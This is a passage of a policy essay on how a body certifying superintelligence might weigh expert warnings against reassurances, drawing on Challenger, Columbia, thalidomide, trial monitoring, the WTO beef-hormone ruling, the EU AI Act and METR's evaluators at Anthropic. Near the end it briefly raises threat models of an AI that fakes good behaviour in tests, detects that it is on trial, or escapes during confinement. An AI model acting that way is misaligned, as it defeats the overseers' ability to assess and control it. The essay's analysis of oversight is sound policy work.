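A similar condition already exists for germline editing, which makes genetic changes that a patient's descendants inherit. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, said that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

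The organisers did not call for a ban or a moratorium, according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*. They also expected their position to change. Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* quotes a passage saying that no proposed use yet met the criteria, but that the question "should be revisited on a regular basis".

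Three years later, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) revisited the original condition. By then the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third summit, in 2023, still considered heritable editing unacceptable.

Nobody had met the gene-editing condition after more than seven years, which gives the veto objection some support. But researchers hadn't resolved the safety issues either, so the case doesn't show whether requiring consensus would have blocked a safe treatment. No minority held a veto, and the condition failed to stop one scientist who went ahead on his own. It also required consensus on each proposed use separately, so people might accept editing to prevent a fatal disease but reject editing to make children taller. The Statement,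 by contrast, has one condition for superintelligence as a whole.

Scientists have met a similar condition quickly at least once. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Most of the scientists who had to agree wanted to do the research, so a panel that included committed opponents might have taken much longer.

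The European Union's experience with genetically modified crops fits the charge better. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that it had caused undue delay. The EU's food safety authority assesses each crop, and the member governments then vote. Both approval and rejection require a weighted majority, and the governments have often failed to reach either. In 2001, one developer applied for permission for farmers to grow 1507, an insect-resistant maize. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four abstained, but the opposition was not large enough to reject it.

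When governments deadlock, the decision falls to the European Commission, the EU's executive. It has generally approved imports of modified crops for food and animal feed, but has left applications to grow them in Europe undecided for years. The same split therefore led to permission for imports and an effective ban on cultivation, depending on what the Commission did. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half did.

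Governments whose voters disliked the crops caused this deadlock, not scientific pessimists. The food safety authority had generally found the crops to be as safe as conventional ones. For superintelligence, the European case is therefore a warning about the Statement's demand for public support. A technology can stay blocked for many years despite a very wide scientific consensus if permission also depends on politics.

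### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

A needless prohibition can kill people whom nobody can identify. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many people died because Japan stopped producing nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. All of Japan's reactors had stopped within 14 months, and power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead. This made electricity more expensive, especially in regions that had relied on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region and by 14% in Okinawa, which had never had nuclear power.

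Neidell and colleagues used these regional differences to separate the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster. They collected monthly data on Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014 and worked in three steps:

1. They measured how households responded to higher prices. A 10% increase reduced electricity use by about 3%, and people cut back more in winter than in summer.
2. They compared deaths with hourly temperatures. A day below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.7% compared with a day at 15–19°C.
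3. They tested whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive. It did when the temperature was below freezing, and they found no clear effect at milder temperatures.

Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating, so the likely explanation is that people kept their homes colder to save money. The higher prices caused an estimated 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. Those cities contain 28% of Japan's population. If people elsewhere responded the same way, the national total would be more than 4,500.

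For comparison, the study cites 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. It concludes that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident did. This conclusion depends on the extrapolation to the whole country, since the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the accident's 1,362.

The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because the shutdown could only prevent future accidents, and the study doesn't estimate how many people those would have killed. Most of the accident's deaths came from the evacuation, which was also a precaution. The abstract of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), reports the increase in deaths during very cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident. The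 estimate could also understate the shutdown's total harm, because it excludes deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution.

The shutdown didn't result from an expert veto, and it took away a source of about 30% of Japan's electricity, whereas refusing to certify a superintelligence would withhold something people don't yet have. But the study is good evidence for part of the optimists' complaint. Nobody could have said which of the people who died in those winters would have lived if electricity had been cheaper. A certifying body that counted only identifiable victims would likewise underestimate the harm of refusing a safe system.

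### Redesigning and reapplying

Defenders of the condition can reply that a refusal needn't be final, since Tegmark's licensing proposal would let companies reapply. He gave the example of a promising antibiotic that contains lead. If the company can't show that the lead is safe, it can try making the drug without lead.

Even if certification required unanimity, applying repeatedly would improve a safe system's chances if the experts' mistakes were independent between attempts. A safe system with a 36% chance of passing each time would have a 74% chance of passing within three attempts and 89% within five. In practice, an expert who objected once would probably object again until the developer answered the objection, so redesigning the system would help more than reapplying.

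Reapplying also gives unsafe systems more chances to be approved. If a developer repairs only the faults that the experts find, the remaining faults could be the ones the experts can't see. Each new application would then make the experts' shared blind spots more important, and approval after ten rounds of repairs could be less reassuring than approval after one.

The right to reapply also does little good if the body has got into the habit of refusing. Ball fears that regulation locks in early assumptions, and told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency".

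Tegmark also replied that rejecting the Statement means letting companies build superintelligence without any real consensus that people can control it or even want it. Anthony Aguirre complained in Hardin's press release that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". Without a condition, a single developer could make the decision for everyone, including people in other countries who will never use its products.

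This is a strong argument for having some condition, but not necessarily the one in the Statement. As thezvi describes the dispute, Ball and another critic offered only a choice between building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible and creating a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Thezvi thought there were other options. Defenders of the Statement make a similar mistake if they assume that the only alternative to its condition is no condition.

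### Experts who think control is impossible

No redesign would satisfy someone who believes that humans could never control a superintelligence. In Hardin's press release, the actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding and control. Some experts agree, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has argued for years that the control problem has no solution. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* acknowledges that some people want a permanent ban.

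Some optimists are just as immovable. In Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), the writer calls creating superintelligent "mind children" humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty", and says that this belief obliges him to oppose any ban. An objection from someone who always objects, whether optimist or pessimist, gives no information about a particular system.

On the panel of 20 that allows two objections, one expert who always objects would reduce a safe system's chance of approval from 92% to 75%. Two would reduce it to 40%, and three would make approval impossible. Pessimists therefore have a veto whenever the experts who reject superintelligence in principle outnumber the objections that the rule allows. If 15% of a field held this view, no system could win the agreement of 90% of the field.

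The body can't exclude these experts, because they may be right. If control is impossible, every superintelligence is unsafe and the body should never certify one. If their argument is wrong, it must contain a mistake that other experts could find. Since the argument applies to all superintelligent systems, the body could examine it once instead of letting the same experts block each application.

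Removing the pessimists' veto might not be enough to get a system approved. Suppose the body decides that the argument that no superintelligence can be controlled has a 2% chance of being correct, and that an uncontrollable superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. The risk from any system is then at least 2%, so a body with a 1% threshold would refuse them all, even if nobody on the panel objected. Good test results wouldn't help much if, according to the argument, a system would behave well for years before anyone lost control of it. An optimist would have to find a mistake in the argument or persuade the body to accept more risk.

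## Existing institutions that treat warnings and reassurances differently

Space agencies, drug regulators and trade tribunals have long dealt with experts who disagree about danger. Most treat warnings differently from reassurances. The difference is usually in what each allows people to do, and seldom in how much anyone must believe it. Their records also show how a cautious rule can end up having the opposite effect without anyone deciding to change it.

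### The night before Challenger

NASA's rules for the space shuttle favoured warnings. Before each launch, every contractor had to certify in writing that its parts were ready to fly, and managers at several levels had to agree. The night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints might not seal in the cold. The launch went ahead anyway. Hot gas leaked through one of the joints, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

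The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the argument over the launch from testimony. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F. George Hardy, of the NASA centre that oversaw the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, which gave Thiokol a veto at that point.

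Its managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. The senior manager in the room told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launch without polling the engineers, and one of the four signed a fax with the recommendation. When NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

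So the company could stop the launch, but its engineers had to go through managers who, the commission concluded, reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. NASA had also put a formal constraint on further launches after O-ring damage in 1985, but the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, could waive it himself. He did so for six flights in a row without the knowledge of the officials above him.

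During the call, the burden of proof also shifted to those opposing the launch. Lund testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that it took him several days to notice how unusual this was. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had asked for more data to show that temperature alone was a serious concern. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, observed that proving failure was impossible anyway. Five of the seals held on the day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

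Nobody at NASA announced a new rule. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Hardy thought the discussion was ordinary, and Thiokol's senior manager said NASA's criticism had made little difference to him. Mulloy also had a real complaint that a 53°F limit was too strict. He said it would be a new launch rule, invented the night before a flight, that might ground the shuttle until April.

The commission's finding that NASA seemed to want proof of danger concerns Rockwell, the contractor that built the shuttle. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA's managers had calculated that the ice wouldn't hit the shuttle, and they didn't take Rockwell's statement as an objection. The commission agreed that the statement was ambiguous, and the ice did not cause the accident. But if the people who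 want to launch carry the burden of proof, a contractor's statement that it can't assure safety is enough to stop the launch.

### Columbia's missing photographs

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke up on its way home after 16 days in orbit, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when normally somebody had to prove that it was safe.

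This time the engineers asked only for the Defense Department to photograph the wing, not for anyone to stop anything. People at NASA and its contractors made three separate requests, and none produced a picture. Managers asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without telling them how. The engineers had to show that the foam threatened the flight before they could get the photographs they needed to find out whether it did.

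Managers required much less support for a reassurance. When an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles told them that the damage would only be a maintenance problem, they welcomed his opinion and sought no others, although he was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, which the foam might have hit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people's positions in the organisation determined how much weight others gave their information. So the worried engineers received less credence than their evidence deserved.

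The engineers also discounted a warning from a computer program called Crater, which predicted that the foam would have gone deeper than the tiles were thick. Crater was known to overestimate damage, but the piece of foam was three times as wide as the largest for which anyone had validated the program. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that hidden safety margins make chemicals look too dangerous. The response to Crater shows the opposite problem, which is that when people know an estimate contains a margin, they subtract an amount of their own choosing and may dismiss a real warning.

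Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA treated flights that had survived a fault as evidence that the fault was tolerable. This was weaker evidence than it seemed. Even if every shuttle flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last one would succeed. Of the 113 shuttle flights up to and including Columbia's last, two were lost.

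Neither investigation can show how often the engineers' warnings were right, because flights that land safely don't get such investigations. NASA did sometimes ground the shuttles for months, for example over faulty wiring. The accidents are better evidence about how strong a warning should have to be to justify a given response. A warning too weak to justify cancelling a launch may still justify photographing the shuttle in orbit to check for damage. The manager who chaired the mission's meetings thought little could be done about foam damage during the flight, but investigators later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early.

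### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, so a reviewer's silence had the same effect as a reassurance. For more than a year, Kelsey repeatedly told the company that its evidence of safety was inadequate, and each time the 60 days started again.

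Kelsey's first specific worry was nerve damage. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reporting it in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked Richardson-Merrell to investigate, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her and to her superiors, who could have overruled her but didn't. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and in March 1962 Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 of the known cases were in the United States.

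Kelsey kept the drug off the market mainly because the company had to show that it was safe and couldn't. Even someone who fully believed the warning about nerve damage would have had no reason to expect missing limbs, so the case doesn't prove that regulators should believe pessimists. Requiring proof of safety can catch dangers that no expert has thought of yet, which is a considerable advantage for a body judging a new kind of technology.

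Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide stopped only its sale. The company could still legally send the drug to doctors for "investigational" use, and it supplied more than 1,000 of them. Some of the 17 American children harmed by thalidomide were exposed this way. A developer allowed to use an uncertified superintelligence internally would have a similar loophole. In 1962, Congress tightened the rules on experimental drugs and stopped drugs from being approved automatically when the FDA didn't object. The FDA then had to find a drug safe and effective before anyone could sell it.

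Strictness has also harmed patients. Critics of the FDA later complained of a "drug lag", with Americans waiting years longer than Europeans for some useful medicines. The FDA eventually approved thalidomide itself, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. By then the agency knew what the danger was, so it could require strict measures to prevent patients from becoming pregnant.

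### Trials that stop sooner for harm

Large medical trials often have an independent monitoring board that reviews the results while the trial is running. The board can recommend stopping the trial because the treatment seems harmful, or because it works so well that withholding it from the other patients would be wrong. The trial's sponsor makes the final decision.

Boards that monitor clinical trials commonly accept weaker early evidence of harm than of benefit when deciding whether to stop a trial. Under one widely used rule, a board that plans to look at the data five times would stop for benefit at the first look only if chance alone would produce so large a difference at most about five times in a million. Another standard rule, which some trials use for harm, would let the board stop at the same look for a difference that chance would produce 1.6% of the time. The gap closes as the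 data accumulate. Many boards judge harm without a fixed limit.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a 1980s study of heart patients, shows why warnings need a separate procedure. It tested drugs that doctors were already prescribing after heart attacks to suppress irregular heartbeats. The designers were so confident in the drugs that they first planned a statistical test for benefit alone. The monitoring board wanted a limit for harm as well, and in 1989 it recommended stopping two of the drugs early. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients taking those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

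Early good results can mislead too. In AML12, a British leukaemia trial, an extra course of chemotherapy seemed at first to cut deaths by about half. The monitoring board let the trial continue, and the advantage disappeared.

A board stops a trial sooner for harm than for benefit because the people in the trial are the ones at risk, whereas a finding of benefit has to convince doctors everywhere, and the trial has to run long enough for side effects to appear. The unequal rules don't imply that bad results are more believable than good ones, so a board that needs only a 1.6% result to stop for harm should still consider that the result could be a fluke. The lower bar for harm also means that a run of bad luck can end a trial of a good treatment.

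### Drug approval that is sometimes too strict

The examples of shuttle engineers and monitoring boards mostly support caution. But a calculation about drug approval shows that weighing the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one can also lead to a looser rule. The usual statistical standard gives a drug that doesn't work a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out that the conventional numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less harm than rejecting a drug that dying patients need.

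They worked out what the standard should be for 25 of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States. For each disease, they used national data on its severity to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. As a worst case, they assumed that ineffective drugs also had side effects. They counted both the patients in the trial and those who would need treatment afterwards, and chose the trial's size and standard together to minimise the expected harm.

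| Disease | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal false-positive rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The uniform 2.5% standard is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

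As a simplified example of the change, suppose companies test 1,000 drugs that work and 1,000 that don't, in trials that would identify 80% of the effective ones under the usual standard. The trials stay the same size throughout.

| Chance of passing an ineffective drug | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 12 | 707 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 800 |
| 27.9% | 279 | 987 |

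Going from 2.5% to 27.9% lets through 254 more useless drugs and 187 more useful ones. That is worthwhile if losing a useful drug is at least 1.4 times as bad as approving a useless one. This is plausibly true for pancreatic cancer, because patients in the last stage have little to lose from a drug that fails. Montazerhodjat and Lo cite a five-year survival rate of 1% for these patients.

This calculation gives no extra weight to anyone's opinion of the drug. The disease changes only the standard that the evidence must meet. The percentages aren't comparable with a certifying body's threshold, though, because a 27.9% standard means that 27.9% of ineffective drugs would pass. In the example, the chance that an approved drug is ineffective would be 22%.

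An optimist could argue, as Bostrom's surgery analogy does, that everyone alive is like the cancer patient. But a patient can refuse an experimental drug, and a regulator can withdraw one that turns out to be useless. Neither is possible with a superintelligence that kills everyone. The calculation avoids one problem with setting standards case by case, because it takes the severity of each disease from public statistics rather than the company's promises, but no comparable statistics exist for the benefits of superintelligence.

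### When a minority of scientists is enough

In 1989 the European Community banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada later challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and most of the scientific evidence supported their case. WTO rules let each government choose how much to protect its consumers, but require it to base food safety restrictions on an assessment of the risk.

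The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, ruled in 1998 that such an assessment need not follow the majority of scientists. Governments may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent. The danger does not have to reach any minimum size. The ruling also put the initial burden of proof on the countries challenging the ban.

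The WTO ruling resembles Peterson's rule that a decision maker may believe a claim if at least some experts do, but it applies only to warnings. A government may rely on a respected minority's warning to support a restriction, though it doesn't have to. Exporters get no matching right to sell a product that a respected minority considers safe.

The Community still lost, because its minority opinion wasn't specific enough. An American scientist, George Lucier, had estimated that of every million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body noted that he hadn't studied hormone residues in meat himself. The studies that had examined the residues found the meat safe when farmers used the hormones properly. The Community also feared that farmers would misuse the hormones. The Appellate Body accepted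 this as a legitimate risk to consider, but found that the Community hadn't properly assessed it and that the precautionary principle didn't excuse this failure.

A certifying body that followed this ruling could refuse to certify a system because two pessimists on a panel of nine objected, provided those two had studied the danger in question. A general essay about why superintelligence is dangerous would not be enough. The ruling sets a standard for the quality of a warning, but meeting that standard doesn't make the warning more likely to be true than the evidence indicates.

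The Community could also keep the ban despite the result, if it accepted trade penalties. It did so, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose penalties worth $116.8 million a year. The two sides settled a decade later, with the ban still in place and a larger import quota for beef from untreated cattle. Nobody has shown whether the ban prevented any cancers, so it isn't clear which side was wrong.

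### Alerts under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model belongs in the Act's stricter category for models with "systemic risk". An alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern.

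The Commission may respond to an alert by demanding information or evaluating the model, but it can also ignore the alert. If it finds a serious problem, it can ask the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that doesn't comply. The experts can therefore formally request an examination, which is roughly the power Columbia's engineers lacked.

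The Act leaves the procedure for alerts to separate rules from the Commission. The number of votes required makes a large difference to pessimists, because on the panel of nine, the two pessimists could issue an alert if two votes were enough but not if it took a majority. A low requirement is much easier to defend for an alert than for a refusal, because a mistaken alert leads only to an investigation.

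The Act gives the experts no matching alert for rules that are too strict. They can advise the AI Office that a model doesn't belong in the stricter category, but it is mainly companies that complain of excess strictness. A company whose model exceeds the Act's computing threshold, the same 10^25 operations as in the Sanders-Casar bill, can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has put a model in the stricter category on its own initiative or after an alert, a company with new and detailed reasons can ask for a reassessment six months later, and every six months after that.

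An independent scientist who sees a danger can take it to the panel, but one who thinks a model is being held back unnecessarily must rely on the company to make the argument. The Commission may reasonably discount that argument because the company has money at stake. The arrangement is too new to tell whether it produces more missed dangers or more needless investigations.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

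In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. By October it had admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they have company equipment and a workspace. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

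*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive details but cannot veto METR's conclusions. This gives METR a right to report, but Anthropic still decides whether to release a model.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei in which evaluators verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. A damning report might lead customers, employees or a government to act, but it doesn't oblige the company to wait, and a favourable report doesn't oblige it to go ahead.

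Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges, writing a month before the METR team's access became public, objected that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The comparison does fail there, since a bank can't send its supervisors home when it dislikes their findings. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. These ties are harder to judge, because they might make an evaluator reluctant to criticise, but an outsider with no connections might miss what an insider would notice.

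The freedom to publish still makes a reassurance more informative. Suppose an evaluator would find a serious problem in 80% of unsafe systems and would wrongly report one in 10% of safe systems. A clean report from one evaluator, chosen in advance, lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 2% to about 0.5%. If a company could hire four independent evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, an unsafe system would have a 59% chance of getting at least one clean report. That report would lower the probability only to 1.2%, so with a 1% threshold, only the report from the evaluator chosen in advance should lead to a certificate. A company that can't suppress bad reports has good reason to want this known, because it makes its favourable reports more credible.

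### Power to pause without extra belief

| Institution | Effect of a warning | Effect of a reassurance | Who can overrule the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1986 | A contractor's formal objection stops a launch | A signed recommendation lets it proceed | The contractor's managers |
| FDA, 1960 | A reviewer's objection stops sales | Silence for 60 days permits them | The reviewer's superiors |
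| Trial monitoring boards | Moderate early evidence can end a trial | Early benefit must be overwhelming | The trial's sponsor |
| World Trade Organization | A specific minority warning can support a ban | A majority's reassurance doesn't automatically defeat the ban | The government, at the price of trade penalties |
| EU scientific panel | An alert can start an investigation | No equivalent alert | The European Commission |
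| METR at Anthropic | Publication | Publication | Anthropic |

None of these rules treats a warning as more likely to be true than an equally well-supported reassurance. The first three give warnings more power to stop something, the WTO ruling lets governments rely on warnings to defend a ban, and the EU's panel can use them to prompt an inquiry. METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives a warning no more formal power than a reassurance. At NASA, rank and habit led people to give reassurances more credence than warnings.

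The Challenger launch shows why decision-makers often need not give a warning extra credence to act on it. Suppose NASA's managers had thought that the engineers were probably mistaken and that the cold raised the chance of losing the shuttle only from 2% to 4%. They would have expected a safe flight either way, but halving the risk to seven lives would still have justified waiting a few days for warmer weather. The same managers could reasonably have wanted much better evidence before agreeing to a permanent ban on launches below 53°F.

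But the power to pause does little good if someone with an interest in the outcome can stop a warning before it reaches the people who hold that power. Kelsey could raise her objection directly with the company, with immediate legal effect, whereas Boisjoly first had to persuade his own managers. An engineer who found a serious flaw at an AI company would also have to persuade managers first if the certifying body accepted evidence only from the developer's management.

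## Rules that favour caution but still hear complaints of excess strictness

A certifying body could receive every warning and still have no way of noticing that it has become too strict. Just as Thiokol's engineers needed a way to raise concerns over their managers' heads, experts who think a refusal is pointless need a way to object to it. Otherwise, the body will learn only about mistakes caused by leniency. Food safety and nuclear regulators have had to create channels for such objections because the industries they regulate constantly complain about strictness.

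### One published ratio, used once

The body could publish how much worse it considers wrongly permitting a system than wrongly prohibiting one, use that ratio to set a threshold, and use it nowhere else. Its experts would leave the stakes out of their estimates, so the body wouldn't count caution twice.

Such a rule would also hold both kinds of dissenter to the same standard of evidence, such as giving reasons that other experts can check. A pessimist who says the system hides its abilities would have to point to the test logs, and an optimist who blames an alarming result on faulty software would have to identify the fault.

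The European Commission's guidelines in *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) adopt part of this rule. They tell decision makers not to confuse the precautionary principle, which is for managing risk, with the caution scientists apply when assessing data. They also call the choice of an acceptable risk a political responsibility, so scientists would estimate the danger and governments would choose the threshold.

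The Commission openly gives public health more weight than economic considerations, but it doesn't say how much more. That may be precise enough for a decision about a pesticide. But a safe superintelligence might cure diseases, so health would be on both sides of the comparison, and the certifying body would need a numerical weight.

Even if the ratio is published, the result for the panel of nine still depends on whether the ratio is above or below about 20. An optimist can fairly object that whoever sets the ratio decides the result. Someone who wanted a permanent ban could choose 999 to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. Eight of the nine experts put the danger above that, so the system would fail however the body combined their estimates.

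But a body that keeps its ratio secret, or has never worked one out, still uses one, and nobody can challenge it. The objection is a reason to control who chooses the ratio and when. If a legislature fixes it before any developer applies, nobody can choose it to block a particular system. The European Commission also wants precautions to be consistent with those in similar fields where the data are complete. A legislature that chose 999 to 1 would then have to explain why it tolerates more risk elsewhere. This constraint is weak for superintelligence, because few other technologies could cause human extinction.

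The legislature would also have to fix the method of combining estimates in advance. At any ratio between about 20 and 199, the body would refuse certification if it used the panel's average and grant it if it used the median, which is 0.5%. It could therefore publish its ratio and still get the verdict it wanted by choosing the method afterwards.

### Refusals that the body must review

Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization agreement applied in the beef hormone ruling covers cases where the scientific evidence is insufficient. It lets a government restrict a product provisionally, based on the relevant information available. The government must then seek the information it needs to assess the risk more objectively, and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time".

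The duty to investigate therefore falls on the government that imposed the restriction. A certifying body that followed the same rule and refused a system would have to commission its own tests, or at least make sure tests were done, rather than wait for the developer to come back.

The European Commission's guidelines apply a similar approach outside food safety. A precaution should last as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, and governments should re-examine it regularly as the science develops. Governments may not use tight budgets or political priorities as an excuse for long delays in the research. But neither the guidelines nor Article 5.7 sets a date for a restriction to expire. The Commission stresses that "provisional" refers to the state of knowledge, not a time limit.

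This leaves optimists with a serious complaint. Data on superintelligence might stay inconclusive for decades, and a provisional refusal would then be a permanent ban in practice, even if it were reviewed regularly. It is also unclear under Article 5.7 whether a restriction becomes unlawful if the government never does the research, or whether the government would merely still have to do it. A certifying body could avoid both problems by stating, whenever it refuses a system, which evidence would change its mind and what happens if it fails to look for that evidence.

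A firm review date would help too, but pessimists have reason to dislike one. The developer would have months to prepare and might have the support of its investors and its government. American nuclear regulation is moving towards firm dates. An executive order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, to set fixed deadlines for evaluating and approving licences. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), these include an 18-month limit on applications to build and operate a reactor. A regulator that reaches its deadline before finishing its analysis will be tempted to approve, because refusing would look like its own failure.

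The certifying body can reduce this pressure by letting the date trigger only a review. If the review is inconclusive, the refusal stands. The FDA had the opposite default when Frances Kelsey was assessing thalidomide, since a drug application was approved automatically if the agency did not respond within 60 days.

Reviews should also be able to lead to more caution. In a later round of the hormone dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that evidence once considered sufficient can become insufficient when new findings cast doubt on it. A pessimist could use the same argument to reopen a certificate, but that would help only while people could still switch the system off.

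A review can change the panel's result only if the experts have new evidence to consider. Suppose the body refuses to certify the system under a 1% threshold and spends a year on tests, and the results are six times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If all nine experts accept the results, the pessimists' estimates fall from 20% to 4%, the middle six's fall below 0.1%, and the average drops to 0.9%, so the body certifies the system.

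The two pessimists might instead dismiss the tests, arguing that the system could have faked its good behaviour, and stay at 20%. The average would then remain above 4.4% even if the other seven became completely certain that the system was safe. With a 1% threshold and a plain average, a single expert on a panel of nine who never goes below 9% can block certification indefinitely. That expert effectively has a veto, which reviews don't remove. The body would have to examine the pessimists' reason for dismissing the tests by the same standard it applies to everyone else, and discount their estimates if the reason didn't meet it.

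### Permission in stages

The body could also certify a system for limited use. It might first let the developer run the system in isolation, then let it work on a few narrow problems, and only then consider a general release. The Commission's guidelines list several measures milder than a ban, including reduced exposure, tighter controls and provisional limits. Under the guidelines, a total ban is sometimes disproportionate but may also be the only possible response.

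For products that need approval before sale, such as drugs and pesticides, the guidelines bar governments from authorising a substance whose risk to health they can't yet evaluate, except for testing. A similar exception would partly answer Dean Ball's complaint that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building much of it.

Under the traditional American procedure for nuclear licensing, a company first gets a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to operate it. An unfinished reactor can't melt down, so the second decision comes before most of the danger.

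*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that a new rule lets companies applying for a commercial licence rely on results from demonstration reactors run under Department of Energy and Department of War programmes. The companies must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Regulators could similarly require a superintelligence developer to identify how deployment would differ from a confined trial. The differences might include the number of users, access to the internet, and whether the system could tell that it was on trial.

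Pessimists can reply that stages are useless if the first failure is irreversible. An unsafe superintelligence might escape during the trial, or behave safely until its general release. Whether this objection defeats the idea depends on how many unsafe systems the trial would expose before they did harm.

At the panel's average estimate of 4.8%, there is one unsafe system for about every 20 safe ones. A 1% threshold allows one for every 99, so the trial has to remove about four out of five unsafe systems. It makes no difference whether the remaining one causes its catastrophe during the trial or afterwards. The table gives this share for different estimates of the danger, assuming that safe systems always pass.

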